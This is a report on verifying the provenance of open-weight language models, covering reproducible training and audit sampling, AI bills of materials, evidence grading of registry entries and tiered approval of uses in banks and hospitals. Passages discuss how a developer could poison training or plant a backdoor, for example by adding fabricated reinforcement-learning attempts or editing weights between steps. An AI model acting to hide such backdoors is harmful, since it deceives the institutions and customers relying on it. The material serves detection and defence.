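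A hospital would check the manufacturer's signature, then compare the hashes in the report with those of the published code, data and weights. Nobody has to repeat the training, so rounding differences aren't a problem. If the developer keeps its data private, the public can't make the full comparison, but an auditor with confidential access could.

The hospital then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer, and trust that attackers can't break into the protected part of the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is awkward for an international agreement. It could also be awkward for a bank. NVIDIA makes GPUs with this feature and publishes its own Nemotron models, so if it trained one on its own attested GPUs, it would be vouching for its own training run.

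So far, researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues expect the size limit to ease now that GPUs as well as ordinary processors support attestation. For now, attestation may be most useful when a supplier fine-tunes a public model, since the bank can check the base model's hash separately.

### How Open-1B makes training repeatable

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model whose pretraining anyone can repeat exactly, even on different hardware. To make this possible, Donaghy and colleagues had to remove every source of variation from the training. They call Open-1B the first fully auditable open-source language model.

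Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip. It always rounds twice when computing *a* × *b* + *c*, and it replaces numbers very close to zero with zero. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in a sequence, so the number doesn't depend on which processor uses it.

Open-1B's training software also fixes the order of the data. It uses the seed, 42, to arrange the whole corpus into one numbered sequence of passages, whereas most training software distributes text differently when the number of GPUs changes. Passage 75 goes to GPU 27 in a run with 48 GPUs and to GPU 3 in a run with eight, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same training step.

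The GPUs then have to combine their results in a fixed order. Adding the results on one machine in the ordinary way gives a total that differs from standard cluster software's by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change the hash completely.

After each of the 80,957 steps, the software hashed the text used, the weights, the calculated adjustments to the weights and the optimizer's stored values. Gensyn published these hashes, the full dataset and a checkpoint from every 100th step.

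To replay a step, an auditor's machine processes the text that each of the 48 GPUs handled in turn, combines the results in the cluster's order, updates the weights and compares the hashes. Gensyn's audit software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers. A step partway between two checkpoints probably takes more work to check, because the auditor first needs the weights from just before it. To check step 4,250, for example, the auditor could start from the checkpoint at step 4,200 and replay the steps in between.

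Gensyn could partly test this during training, because engineering problems interrupted the run several times. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. No outside group appears to have published an audit by early December 2026.

### What repeatability costs

Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens over 29.5 days, using six machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Ordinary PyTorch, the most widely used training software, was 6.8 times faster than the software Gensyn used on one machine and 5.2 times faster on six. Those figures exclude hashing, which adds about six seconds to every step and widens the gap on six machines to about 6.7 times. At PyTorch's measured speed, the same hardware would have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days.

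With 16-bit numbers, Gensyn's repeatable software was 12 times slower than the PyTorch version on one machine. Gensyn limited the slowdown by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise 8-bit numbers.

The slow training also reduced quality, because Gensyn could train on only a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for its similar-sized OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. It scored lower on a trivia test (30.0 to 50.1) but higher on a set of science questions (36.2 to 26.1). On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A bank would struggle to find a use for either, so Open-1B is mainly a demonstration of the method.

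Much larger models are now training in public. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run by the open project Marin that would train a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. Marin documents the data, design and progress online as the run proceeds, which makes it harder to invent a history afterwards, but these records alone don't allow an exact replay. If exact repeatability slowed the run fivefold, it would take more than a year. Marin's model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate its training takes over 600 times as much computation as Open-1B's, and auditors would have to repeat all of it.

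### How many steps auditors have to replay

A single machine can't practically replay all of Open-1B's training. Judging by the speed of Gensyn's eight-GPU machines, one H100 would take about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for the full run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each replay some of the steps.

Replaying only a small sample would be much cheaper, but it gives little protection against a single altered step. If auditors choose *n* different steps at random from the 80,957, then

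P(they catch one altered step) = *n* / 80,957.

To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered step, auditors would have to replay 76,910 steps, or 95% of the run. The share they need to replay falls quickly if the developer altered more steps, because auditors who replay a share *f* of the run miss all *k* altered steps with a probability of about (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Altered steps | Share to replay for a 95% chance of catching at least one | Number of steps |
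|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 76,910 |
| 10 | 26% | about 21,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 240 |

A sample of a few thousand steps would therefore expose a developer that routinely used undisclosed data. But a developer may need only one step to poison the model. A typical Open-1B step processes 4.7 million tokens, more than ten times the number in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. They mixed those documents into the training data, so it isn't clear that poison concentrated in one step would have a lasting effect. A developer could also edit the weights directly between two steps.

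Replaying every step removes this uncertainty. If every step replays correctly, and each starts from the weights that the previous one produced, the published data and code must have produced the final weights. Auditors would need to divide the steps among themselves, because if they each picked steps at random, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked after 80,957 replays, and covering all of them would take around 960,000.

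A bank relying on other people's replays also has to consider whether they really did them. Suppose one auditor in ten is dishonest and three auditors, assigned at random, check each step. An altered step would go unreported only if all three were dishonest, and the probability of that is 0.1%. A false accusation is easy to refute, because anyone can replay the disputed step.

### What a complete replay leaves open

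The audit covers only pretraining, so it provides no evidence about alignment training. Open-1B is a base model that an institution would have to post-train before most uses, and nobody could replay that stage unless the institution took the same precautions.

The check also depends on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call a proprietary library. Even an auditor who distrusts Gensyn has to check its work with its own software, and a fault in the library could produce the same wrong result in every replay. An independent version of RepOps, written from the published rules, would make a match much more convincing. Gensyn also has a commercial interest here. It runs a marketplace where people buy computing power from strangers, and it developed RepOps for *Verde*, a system meant to check that the sellers did the work.

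Even a perfect audit would establish only which data Gensyn used. The auditor can be certain which 332 million documents are in the published mix, but nobody has read them all, so Donaghy and colleagues overstate what an audit can show when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Gensyn took the documents from four public collections and relied mostly on others' filtering, so the mix could contain poisoned pages.

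### Extending replay to reinforcement learning

The same method should work for post-training on example answers, because the developer has the examples before training starts, as it does the web pages for pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model generates much of its own training data during training, by attempting tasks that a program or another model then scores.

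Rounding differences can have a larger effect here. To choose the next word, the software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "approve" if the number is below that word's probability. Suppose the draw is 0.5000000. A machine that calculates the probability as 0.5000001 writes "approve", while one that calculates 0.4999999 writes something else. The rest of the text and its score may then differ too, so the two runs train on different text.

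An exact replay would therefore need repeatable software for generating the attempts as well as for training on them. Gensyn has released a tool for this, and its *Introducing REE* says the tool supports more than 40 open models. The developer would also have to preserve the exact version of whatever scored the attempts and record everything the model received from outside, since a web page an agent visited in March may have changed by June. Large systems often keep generating attempts with slightly old weights while training continues, so the record would have to show which weights produced each attempt and when it entered training.

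A developer could take a shortcut by publishing the attempts and scores and treating them as fixed data. Auditors could then confirm that training on those attempts produced the final weights, but not that the model wrote the attempts, so a developer could plant a backdoor by adding attempts of its own.

*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that open-source reinforcement learning software is less mature than what the leading laboratories use, and that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public. Marin nevertheless post-trained Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model, and Feuer says that all the information needed to reproduce it is public. But someone who followed that recipe would still get different weights unless the software fixed the order of every operation.

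## Writing the registry record

After a hospital has hashed a model's files, tested its ancestry and read its documentation, it knows some facts for certain and has taken others on trust. It records them all in its model registry, which lists every model it holds and what staff may use each one for. The people who later rely on an entry usually haven't seen the evidence behind it, so the entry has to show how the hospital knows each fact, though the main official list of what to record omits this.

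### The G7 minimum elements

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a security hole in a component, an institution can search its SBOMs for the systems that use that component. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group extended the idea to AI in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*.

The list has 50 elements in seven clusters: metadata about the record, the AI system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The 13 model elements and 10 dataset elements matter most for provenance. The table shows eight items from these two clusters.

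| Item | What the author records | What an institution can usually enter for a weights-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Model producer | Organisations that pretrained, post-trained or fine-tuned the model | The name on the developer's page |
| Model hash | Hash of the weights or other model files | A hash it computes itself |
| Model lineage | Earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation, and known derivatives | The developer's statement, plus an ancestry test |
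| Model training properties | Techniques used in every stage of training | A link to the model card or technical report |
| Dataset provenance | Sources, collection, processing and labelling, and how any synthetic data was made | Whatever the developer has described |
| Dataset hash | Hash of the dataset file | Unknown |
| Dataset sensitivity | Whether the data includes personal, copyrighted, financial or medical material | Mostly unknown |
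| Dataset licence | A link to the licence | Mostly unknown |

Lineage is part of the model description element, along with the model's capabilities and limitations, so an author could fill in that element without mentioning any earlier model.

The working group distinguishes the record's author from the model's producer. A developer can be both, but an institution that downloads an open-weight model often has to write the record itself, even though it had no part in the training. A record can name several producers. The record for DeepSeek's Llama-based version of R1 should name both Meta and DeepSeek, because a defence contractor would need to know that both were involved.

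The author can complete the training properties element with just a link to documentation, such as a model card. A bank could do this for Kimi K3.1 Pro by linking to Moonshot's launch post, which describes post-training only in general terms.

The working group tells authors to enter "unknown" when they lack the model's hash, or the version of the model, the system or the tool that produced the record. It gives no such instruction for dataset elements, where users of weights-only models would need it most. But the general rules for SBOMs also apply to AI systems. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners ask authors to state whether they don't know missing information or are withholding it.

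The choice between "withheld" and "unknown" depends on who writes the record. If Moonshot wrote one for Kimi K3.1 Pro and left out the datasets, the right word would be "withheld". A hospital writing the same record would have to put "unknown", even though Moonshot knows which datasets it used. The hospital should therefore also record who is likely to know.

The G7 list is voluntary, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). But Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points out that voluntary cybersecurity guidance often ends up in contracts, procurement rules and insurance questionnaires. The list also overlaps with the documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so an institution could use some of the same work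 for both. Since March 2023, US law has required an ordinary SBOM in applications to sell medical devices classed as "cyber devices", and the FDA may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient.

### A complete record can still be wrong

None of the 50 elements records whether or how anyone checked a statement. The closest are the author's signature and the "generation context", which is the stage at which the author made the record, for example from source code or from the finished program. Neither shows whether a statement about training data is true.

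Ordinary SBOMs have the same gap. CISA's minimum elements do not cover accuracy or completeness, and CISA suggests that organisations find missing components with tools that analyse the finished program. That is reasonable for ordinary software, because a program that includes a library usually contains recognisable pieces of it. But no tool can do the same for a model's training data, so readers need to know which entries rest only on the developer's word.

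The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may handle this differently. A US national bank would probably want to add one, since the OCC's examiners focus on the actions a system may take.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

SPDX and CycloneDX are widely used file formats for SBOMs. Both can describe AI models, and software can search and exchange files in either format.

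SPDX 3 has a set of fields for AI called the AI profile. Its training field, *informationAboutTraining*, holds a single free-text entry that can cover the data, algorithms, fine-tuning and test results. Software will have trouble telling a careful account from one vague sentence.

The SPDX *AI* profile's own conformance rules cover only licences. Each AI package must have a declared licence, which its producer states, and a concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. A provenance record needs this distinction between declared and concluded information for nearly every entry, but the profile requires it only for licences.

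CycloneDX has more fields for evidence. Since version 1.6, released in April 2024, authors have been able to attach claims, counter-claims, evidence, counter-evidence and a level of confidence to a statement that something meets a standard. An institution can write its own standard. A bank could record Moonshot's claim that it removed hacking data, with the drop in the model's test scores as evidence and its remaining skill as counter-evidence. Authors can also mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown. The bank could mark the dataset list for Motif 3 as incomplete, since its developers say it is.

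According to CycloneDX, version 1.7 of its standard, from October 2025, was the first to support citations. A citation identifies who or what supplied a piece of information, and when. cdxgen's *Type Alias Citation*, part of the documentation for a CycloneDX software library, lists fields for the source, the process, the time and a note, but none for an error rate. An institution can store an error rate as a custom property, which is a name paired with a value. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* allows custom properties for information that has no field of its own.

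CycloneDX is therefore the better choice for recording how each fact is known. But using it doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked those facts, because Ecma International, the standards body that publishes it, defines no mechanism for verifying that a record is accurate or complete.

### What registries and model cards contain in practice

Commercial registries already produce such files. According to JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*, the company's registry records each model's provenance, licence, architecture, inputs and outputs, training context and risk assessment. Users can export this record in either format. The software collects whatever metadata it can find at the model's source, and users can edit some of the fields.

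The metadata for a Hugging Face model can include the author, licence, languages, datasets, base model, architecture, dates and an identifier for the exact version. Developers supply much of this, so an automatic import can fill a bank's registry with their claims before anybody at the bank has read them.

Often there is little to import. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports results from an open-source tool that generates an AI bill of materials for a model and scores its completeness out of 100. Across 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, the average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

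Even these scores overstate how informative the records are, because 20 points are for fields that every record had, such as the name of the file format and a serial number. Another 30 points are for model-card information, such as datasets and limitations, and the average record earned about six of them. Only 39% of the records named any datasets, 17% described technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

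Some of these gaps may come from the tool. None of the records had an entry for intended use, for example, although many developers describe it in their model cards. But people who read the cards themselves also found large gaps. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that nearly 68% of the cards inspected had no information about the training data and about 85% left out the training process. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no card at all.

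Popular models appear to be better documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that, of the 500 most downloaded models, 99.6% had a card, 85% stated a licence and 75.2% included safety information.

The safety figure is probably too high, because it seems to come from a keyword search. The keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a developer who mentioned a model's "capabilities" would count as having mentioned these risks. Chae and colleagues also found that the number of such keywords depended on the developer and hardly at all on a model's popularity, so a bank can't assume that a model with millions of downloads is well documented.

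Developers rarely disclose in any standard way whether they used other models to write training data or judge answers. Model cards also omit some important documents. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, for instance, but their cards don't mention it, so an institution that reads only the card would miss it. Chae and colleagues doubt, however, that such policies are enforceable unless they are part of the licence.

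### Grading the evidence

An institution can fill the gap in these standards by giving every entry an evidence grade. The five grades below are a proposal and do not come from the G7 list, SPDX or CycloneDX.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The institution verified the fact directly | The file has a particular hash |
| Attested | A third party signed a statement that it is true | An auditor with confidential access confirms which datasets the developer used |
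| Inferred | A test with a known error rate supports it | A weight comparison shows that the model shares an origin with another |
| Stated | The developer says so | "We removed security data" |
| Unknown | The institution has no adequate evidence | Whether the training data includes patient records |

Each entry also needs the source or test, the test's error rate if it has one, the date, and the name of anyone who would know more, so that a later reader can repeat the check or ask that person.

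The grades describe kinds of evidence, so evidence in a higher row of the table is not always stronger. An ancestry test with a false-alarm rate of one in a million may be more convincing than a signed statement from an auditor who spent an afternoon with the developer. The institution should therefore note, for each attested entry, what the third party examined and who paid for the work.

A developer's claim about its own data still counts only as "stated", even if the developer signs it. News reports don't raise the grade if the journalists relied on the developer, so three articles that repeat Moonshot's account of its filtering count as one source.

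A test without a known error rate can't support the grade "inferred". For example, a membership inference score for a model with secret training data belongs in a note beside the grade "unknown".

The grade also applies only to the exact wording of an entry. The bank can check "Moonshot's launch post mentions reinforcement learning" by reading the post. "Moonshot used reinforcement learning" is a claim about what happened inside the company, so if the bank has only read the post, the grade stays at "stated".

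The date matters most when a search finds nothing. If a bank looks for a developer's EU training-data summary and finds none, it should write "none found on 5 December 2026", because the developer might publish one the next week.

The last detail, who would know better, separates questions that someone might answer by email from questions that perhaps nobody can answer. Moonshot presumably knows which datasets it used, but it may not know whether any of the web pages in them were poisoned.

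In a CycloneDX file, a citation can hold the source and date, and custom properties can hold the grade, the error rate and the person to ask. Two banks that want to exchange records would have to agree on these property names. The CycloneDX project keeps a public list where organisations can register them.

### Separate entries for pretraining and post-training

The G7 list puts all training under one element, and the training field in SPDX is one block of text. A registry should have at least two entries for training, one for pretraining and one for post-training, because institutions often know much more about one stage than the other. With a single entry for a model built on Open-1B, for example, a reader might think the replay evidence covers the whole model when it covers only pretraining.

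Different companies may also have carried out the two stages. A record for the Llama-based version of R1 should attribute pretraining to Meta and the later training to DeepSeek, and each entry should have its own grade.

Chae and colleagues propose a more detailed template for model cards, with separate rows for training on example answers, training on preferences, human feedback, AI feedback, safety-specific training, adversarial testing and filtering. Developers that used AI feedback would also record which model gave it and whether people checked the results. Few developers publish enough to fill in every row, so a more realistic minimum for a bank's own registry is two entries, plus a third for any separate middle stage.

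### A record for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Suppose a hospital downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and writes its first record on 5 December 2026. It has hashed the files and read the licence, but has not yet run the model or compared its weights with any other model's. The hospital is the record's author and Moonshot AI is the producer.

| Field | Entry | Grade | Source or test | Who would know better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
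| Model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Stated | Hugging Face page | Moonshot |
| Producer | Moonshot AI | Stated | Hugging Face page | Moonshot |
| File hashes | SHA-256 hash of every file, in an attached list | Checked | Computed at download | No one |
| Size | 2.8 trillion parameters | Stated | Hugging Face page | The hospital, by counting them |
| Licence | Written for this model; copy attached | Checked | Read by the legal department | No one |
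| Code supplied with the weights | Custom loading code, not yet reviewed | Checked | Found in the download | No one |
| Base model | Kimi K3 | Stated | Moonshot; no ancestry test yet | Moonshot |
| Other models whose answers were used in training | Unknown | Unknown | No adequate source | Moonshot |
| Pretraining: data sources | Moonshot has described how it collected K3's data, but has not released the datasets | Stated | Moonshot's account of K3 | Moonshot |
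| Pretraining: patient records | Unknown | Unknown | Datasets not public | Moonshot, perhaps |
| Mid-training: exclusions | Moonshot says it removed security-related data | Stated | Moonshot; outsiders can't repeat its comparison | Moonshot |
| Post-training: method | Reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas, also with security tasks removed | Stated | Moonshot's launch material | Moonshot |
| Post-training: rules the model was meant to learn | Unknown | Unknown | Only a general description of the training | Moonshot |
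| Hacking ability | Solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test | Stated | In-house test; error rate unknown | Anyone who tests the weights |
| Backdoors | Unknown | Unknown | No scan yet; published tests of Microsoft's scanner stop at 14 billion parameters | Possibly no one |

Three of the 15 entries are graded "checked", eight "stated" and four "unknown". None is "attested" or "inferred". The hospital could improve some of the grades without Moonshot's help. Counting the parameters would change the grade for size from "stated" to "checked", and comparing the weights with Kimi K3's could change the grade for base model to "inferred", with a p-value. Neither requires running the model, which matters for a model this large.

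Without Moonshot's help, the hospital can change the entry on patient records only from "unknown" to "yes", by extracting a real patient's record from the model. Failed extraction attempts belong in the source column and don't change the grade.

A hospital that followed only the G7 list could have entered just a link to the launch post under training properties. Its record would look more complete than the one above but contain less information.

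### Two common faults

Two common mistakes are recording a developer's claim as fact and leaving a field blank instead of recording that nobody outside the developer knows the answer. The table shows both in a record for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Field | Faulty entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Security data in training | Removed | Moonshot says it removed security-related data from mid-training and reinforcement learning. The released model still solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test. Stated, 5 December 2026. |
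| Patient records in pretraining data | *(blank)* | Unknown. Moonshot has not released the data. Moonshot may know. 5 December 2026. |

Claims tend to get stronger as people pass them on. Suppose an employee shortens Moonshot's statement to "removed", and a manager deciding whether to approve the model for an agent with network access reads that as "can't hack". The manager is then relying on a claim that Moonshot never made, even though nobody lied. Keeping the words "Moonshot says" and the test score in the entry would make this mistake much less likely.

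A blank field could mean that nobody looked, that somebody looked and found nothing, that the question doesn't apply, or that an automatic import failed. Placeholder text is worse because software counts the field as filled, as the tool did with most of the descriptions that Erfan and colleagues collected.

Blanks also distort totals. Suppose a bank has 40 models and wants to know how many were trained on personal data. The registry has "yes" for four, "no" for six and nothing for the other 30. A report that counts only the yeses would put the share at 10%. The true share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 30 were trained on personal data, to 85%, if all of them were. If the 30 entries had read "unknown", the bank would have seen that it couldn't answer the question for three-quarters of its models. The six noes need their grades too, because if all six are graded only "stated", the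 share could be as high as 100%.

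## Assigning a tier and deciding where the model may be used

The hospital's record for Kimi K3.1 Pro has fifteen graded entries, too many for a manager to weigh every time a department asks to use a model. An institution can summarize such a record as a provenance tier, a number from 0 to 3 for how much of a model's history it can check. It can then decide whether to allow each use based on the tier and the harm a failure would cause.

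### Existing ladders and what they grade

White, Haddad and colleagues introduced the Model Openness Framework in 2024 with the Linux Foundation's support. It has three classes, based on what a developer releases under open licences. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and documents such as a model card. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and Class I adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably miss even Class III, because Moonshot wrote its own licence for the model. Switching to an open licence would remove that obstacle, but it would not give a bank any more information about how Moonshot trained the model.

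The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, is a pass-or-fail test. To pass, the developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system, and must provide the weights, the code and information about the training data. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but the developer may hold back data that it can't legally share. Zingg and colleagues consider looser definitions of open data insufficient. This matters to a hospital because it needs the dataset itself, not just a description, to search for patient records.

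SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process used to build software. At build level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record, and at level 3 the service also protects its signing key from the people whose software it builds. These levels don't assess the quality of the source code. A model developer could reach level 3 for the last step, packaging finished weights for download, without documenting the training at all.

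Bank examiners' risk tiers classify uses of AI. Under the OCC's framework, the risk class of a use may depend on its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", roughly how much deciding and acting passes from staff to the system. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including the financial impact on customers, the scope of the system's permissions and its links with other systems. The state examiners' framework also has risk tiers, according to Pape. The OCC's framework is not binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

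An institution choosing among open-weight models needs to grade both the model and the use. A model's openness class or SLSA level is the same whether a bank uses it for meeting notes or for loans. An examiner's risk tier changes with the use, but it could be the same for two models with very different histories.

### Four provenance tiers

The tiers below are a proposal for doing this. No regulator or standards body has adopted them.

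| Tier | What the institution can establish | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It can't tie the file to a publisher, or has not yet done so | Everything |
| 1 | The file matches the publisher's release, and an ancestry test supports the stated origin of the weights. The developer has only described the training | The data and the training |
| 2 | As for Tier 1, and the developer has published the data and the recipe | That this data and recipe produced these weights |
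| 3 | As for Tier 2, and anyone can replay the declared run exactly, or trusted hardware has attested it | The replay software or the chip's manufacturer, and whatever nobody has noticed in the data |

Every download starts in Tier 0. The hospital's copy of K3.1 Pro would stay there until the hospital had compared its hashes with those on Moonshot's official page and tested the weights against Kimi K3's. When a developer says it trained a model from scratch, "no match among the models tested" is enough for Tier 1 if the tests included the most likely parents.

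A copy that a hosting company runs also stays in Tier 0 unless the bank or an auditor can hash the files on the host's machines. Comparing the hosted copy's answers with those of the published weights, as Gao and colleagues did, is too weak to establish which file the host is running.

For Tier 2, the developer must publish all or most of the data and explain what it left out. Nemotron 3 could qualify if NVIDIA describes the data it has no right to redistribute. Motif 3 stays in Tier 1 because its developers don't fully disclose where nearly four trillion tokens came from. Attestation does not make up for secret data, because a bank that can't see the dataset doesn't know what was in it, even if a chip confirms that the training program read a dataset with a certain hash.

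Tier 3 requires only that a replay is possible, so the registry should also state how much of the run outsiders have replayed. As of early December 2026, they appear to have replayed none of Open-1B's run. The possibility of a replay still has some value, because a developer who cheated would risk exposure for as long as the files remained online.

An institution should grade pretraining and post-training separately and give the whole model the lower of the two tiers. A short post-training stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so thorough documentation of pretraining can't make up for undocumented post-training. A derived model's pretraining tier can't be higher than its base model's.

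| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, after the file and ancestry checks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Apertus 1.5, after the same checks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apertus 1.5, fine-tuned by a supplier on private letters | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Open-1B as released | 3 | None | 3 |
| Open-1B, post-trained by a bank with ordinary software | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The bank in the last row knows what it did because it has the data and ran the training itself. An examiner would have to take the bank's word for this, unless the bank used software that makes the training run exactly repeatable.

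Even at Tier 2, users have to trust other companies to some extent. Apertus's alignment data includes answers from other models, and Zingg and colleagues point out that users must therefore partly trust those models' developers too.

### Use classes and the table of gates

Zingg and colleagues conclude that no level of transparency is always best for users, who should also weigh their purpose, security needs, the law, their technical skills and how far they trust the developer. A table that combines tiers with uses covers purpose and part of security needs.

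The proposal sorts uses into three classes. A use is low if a mistake would waste staff time but not affect a customer. It is medium if a mistake could affect a customer but the institution could correct the mistake fairly easily. It is high if a mistake could wrongly deny someone credit, treatment or an insurance payment, or do other harm that is hard to reverse.

These classes don't account for human oversight, although the OCC lets a bank consider it. If oversight lowered the class, a bank could class its credit decisions as a medium use because a loan officer approves each one, then stop requiring that approval because a medium use doesn't need it. It is safer to class the use as if nobody were checking, and to make human approval a condition of that use.

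| | Low use | Medium use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Tier 1 | Allowed | Allowed with conditions | Refused |
| Tier 2 | Allowed | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions |
| Tier 3 | Allowed | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions |

Refusing Tier 0 models even for low-risk uses places little burden on the institution, because it can usually download the developer's own copy for free. Refusing them also keeps out files that might contain malicious code.

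Refusing Tier 1 models for high uses is the hardest entry to justify. The argument for it is that published data gives outsiders a chance to find problems before a customer does. According to Zingg and colleagues, a dishonest developer of a fully open model has to hide a backdoor from people inspecting the data, code and weights, and must also pass all the tests that a closed model would face. But the developer could publish clean data and release weights trained on other data. Tier 2 therefore protects better against careless developers than against dishonest ones. Carelessness is probably the more common problem, but nobody has good figures on either.

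Tiers 2 and 3 have the same entries. A complete replay rules out undisclosed training data, which is useful if somebody later accuses the developer of using it. The replay doesn't reduce the need for any of the conditions, because a model can behave badly even when trained only on the data its developer declared.

| Condition | Medium use | High use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Run only the file whose hash is in the registry | The same |
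| Tests on the institution's own cases | Use past cases, including rare but serious ones, and set the pass mark beforehand | The same, with testers from outside the team that wants the model. Also search the published training data for the institution's main concerns |
| Limited permissions | Give access only to the data and tools that the task needs | The same, and don't let the model change records or start payments |
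| Human approval | A person approves any step that is hard to reverse and monitors the rest | A person approves every output before it takes effect |
| Fallback | Have a tested way to do the work without the model | The same, with a named person who can switch the model off |

A team should set the pass mark before testing a model, because once it has seen the model miss 4% of cases, it may find reasons to accept that rate. A sensible starting point is the error rate of the staff or software now doing the job, measured on the same cases.

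Permissions matter as much as the choice of model. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in. An attacker can do very little with a model that can only read a complaint and return the name of a department, whatever is hidden in the model's weights.

Human approval works only if people have time to check each output and reject the bad ones. An employee who approves 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to check a department name but not an assessment of someone's income. The bank can test this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the employee catches.

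A fallback can be an older model, a simpler program or a team of people. Staff who haven't routed complaints by hand for two years may no longer know how, so the bank should practise switching to the fallback from time to time.

### Three models for three jobs

Suppose a bank is considering Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, and Open-1B. It wants to draft internal documents, route customers' complaints to the right department, and extract income figures from applicants' documents to support credit decisions. It has checked the file and ancestry of all three models. It would have to post-train Open-1B itself.

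| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Tier 1) | Apertus 1.5 (Tier 2) | Open-1B, post-trained by the bank (Tier 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting (low) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but probably too weak |
| Complaint routing (medium) | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions, if it passes the tests |
| Credit-decision support (high) | Refused | Allowed with conditions | Very likely to fail the tests |

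For drafting, cost may decide which model the bank uses. At 4 bits per weight, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so the weights alone would require 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Apertus needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so two such GPUs could hold it, though long documents might need a third. Open-1B needs about 3 gigabytes and would run on a laptop, but it is unlikely to write a useful memo because it scores close to guessing on a broad exam. If the bank used a hosting company to avoid buying hardware for K3.1 Pro, its copy would drop to Tier 0, and the bank could not use it for anything.

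Complaint routing is the use Open-1B is most likely to suit. The model only has to pick a department from a list, and the bank can fine-tune it on thousands of past complaints whose correct department is known. Far smaller models have long done this kind of sorting reasonably well.

Suppose the bank receives 50,000 complaints a year, and 1,000 of them are urgent, for example because they involve fraud or a customer in serious difficulty. The bank tests the models on 600 past urgent complaints. K3.1 Pro sends 6 of them to the ordinary queue and Apertus sends 18, which suggests they would make about 10 and 30 such mistakes a year. Open-1B sends 60 there, which is worse than the bank's staff, so the bank rejects it.

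The bank should choose K3.1 Pro here if it can afford the hardware. Both remaining models are permitted to do the job under the same conditions, but K3.1 Pro would mishandle about 20 fewer urgent complaints a year than Apertus. Apertus's higher tier would be a good reason to choose it only if the two had performed about equally well.

K3.1 Pro would still need a safeguard. If staff review a random 5% of the ordinary queue, they will find an average of 0.5 of the 10 misplaced complaints. Sampling helps the bank notice a rising error rate, but it protects very few of the affected customers. A simple program that sends every complaint containing words such as "fraud" or "bereavement" to a person would probably catch more of the misplaced complaints, and it would keep working if the model failed.

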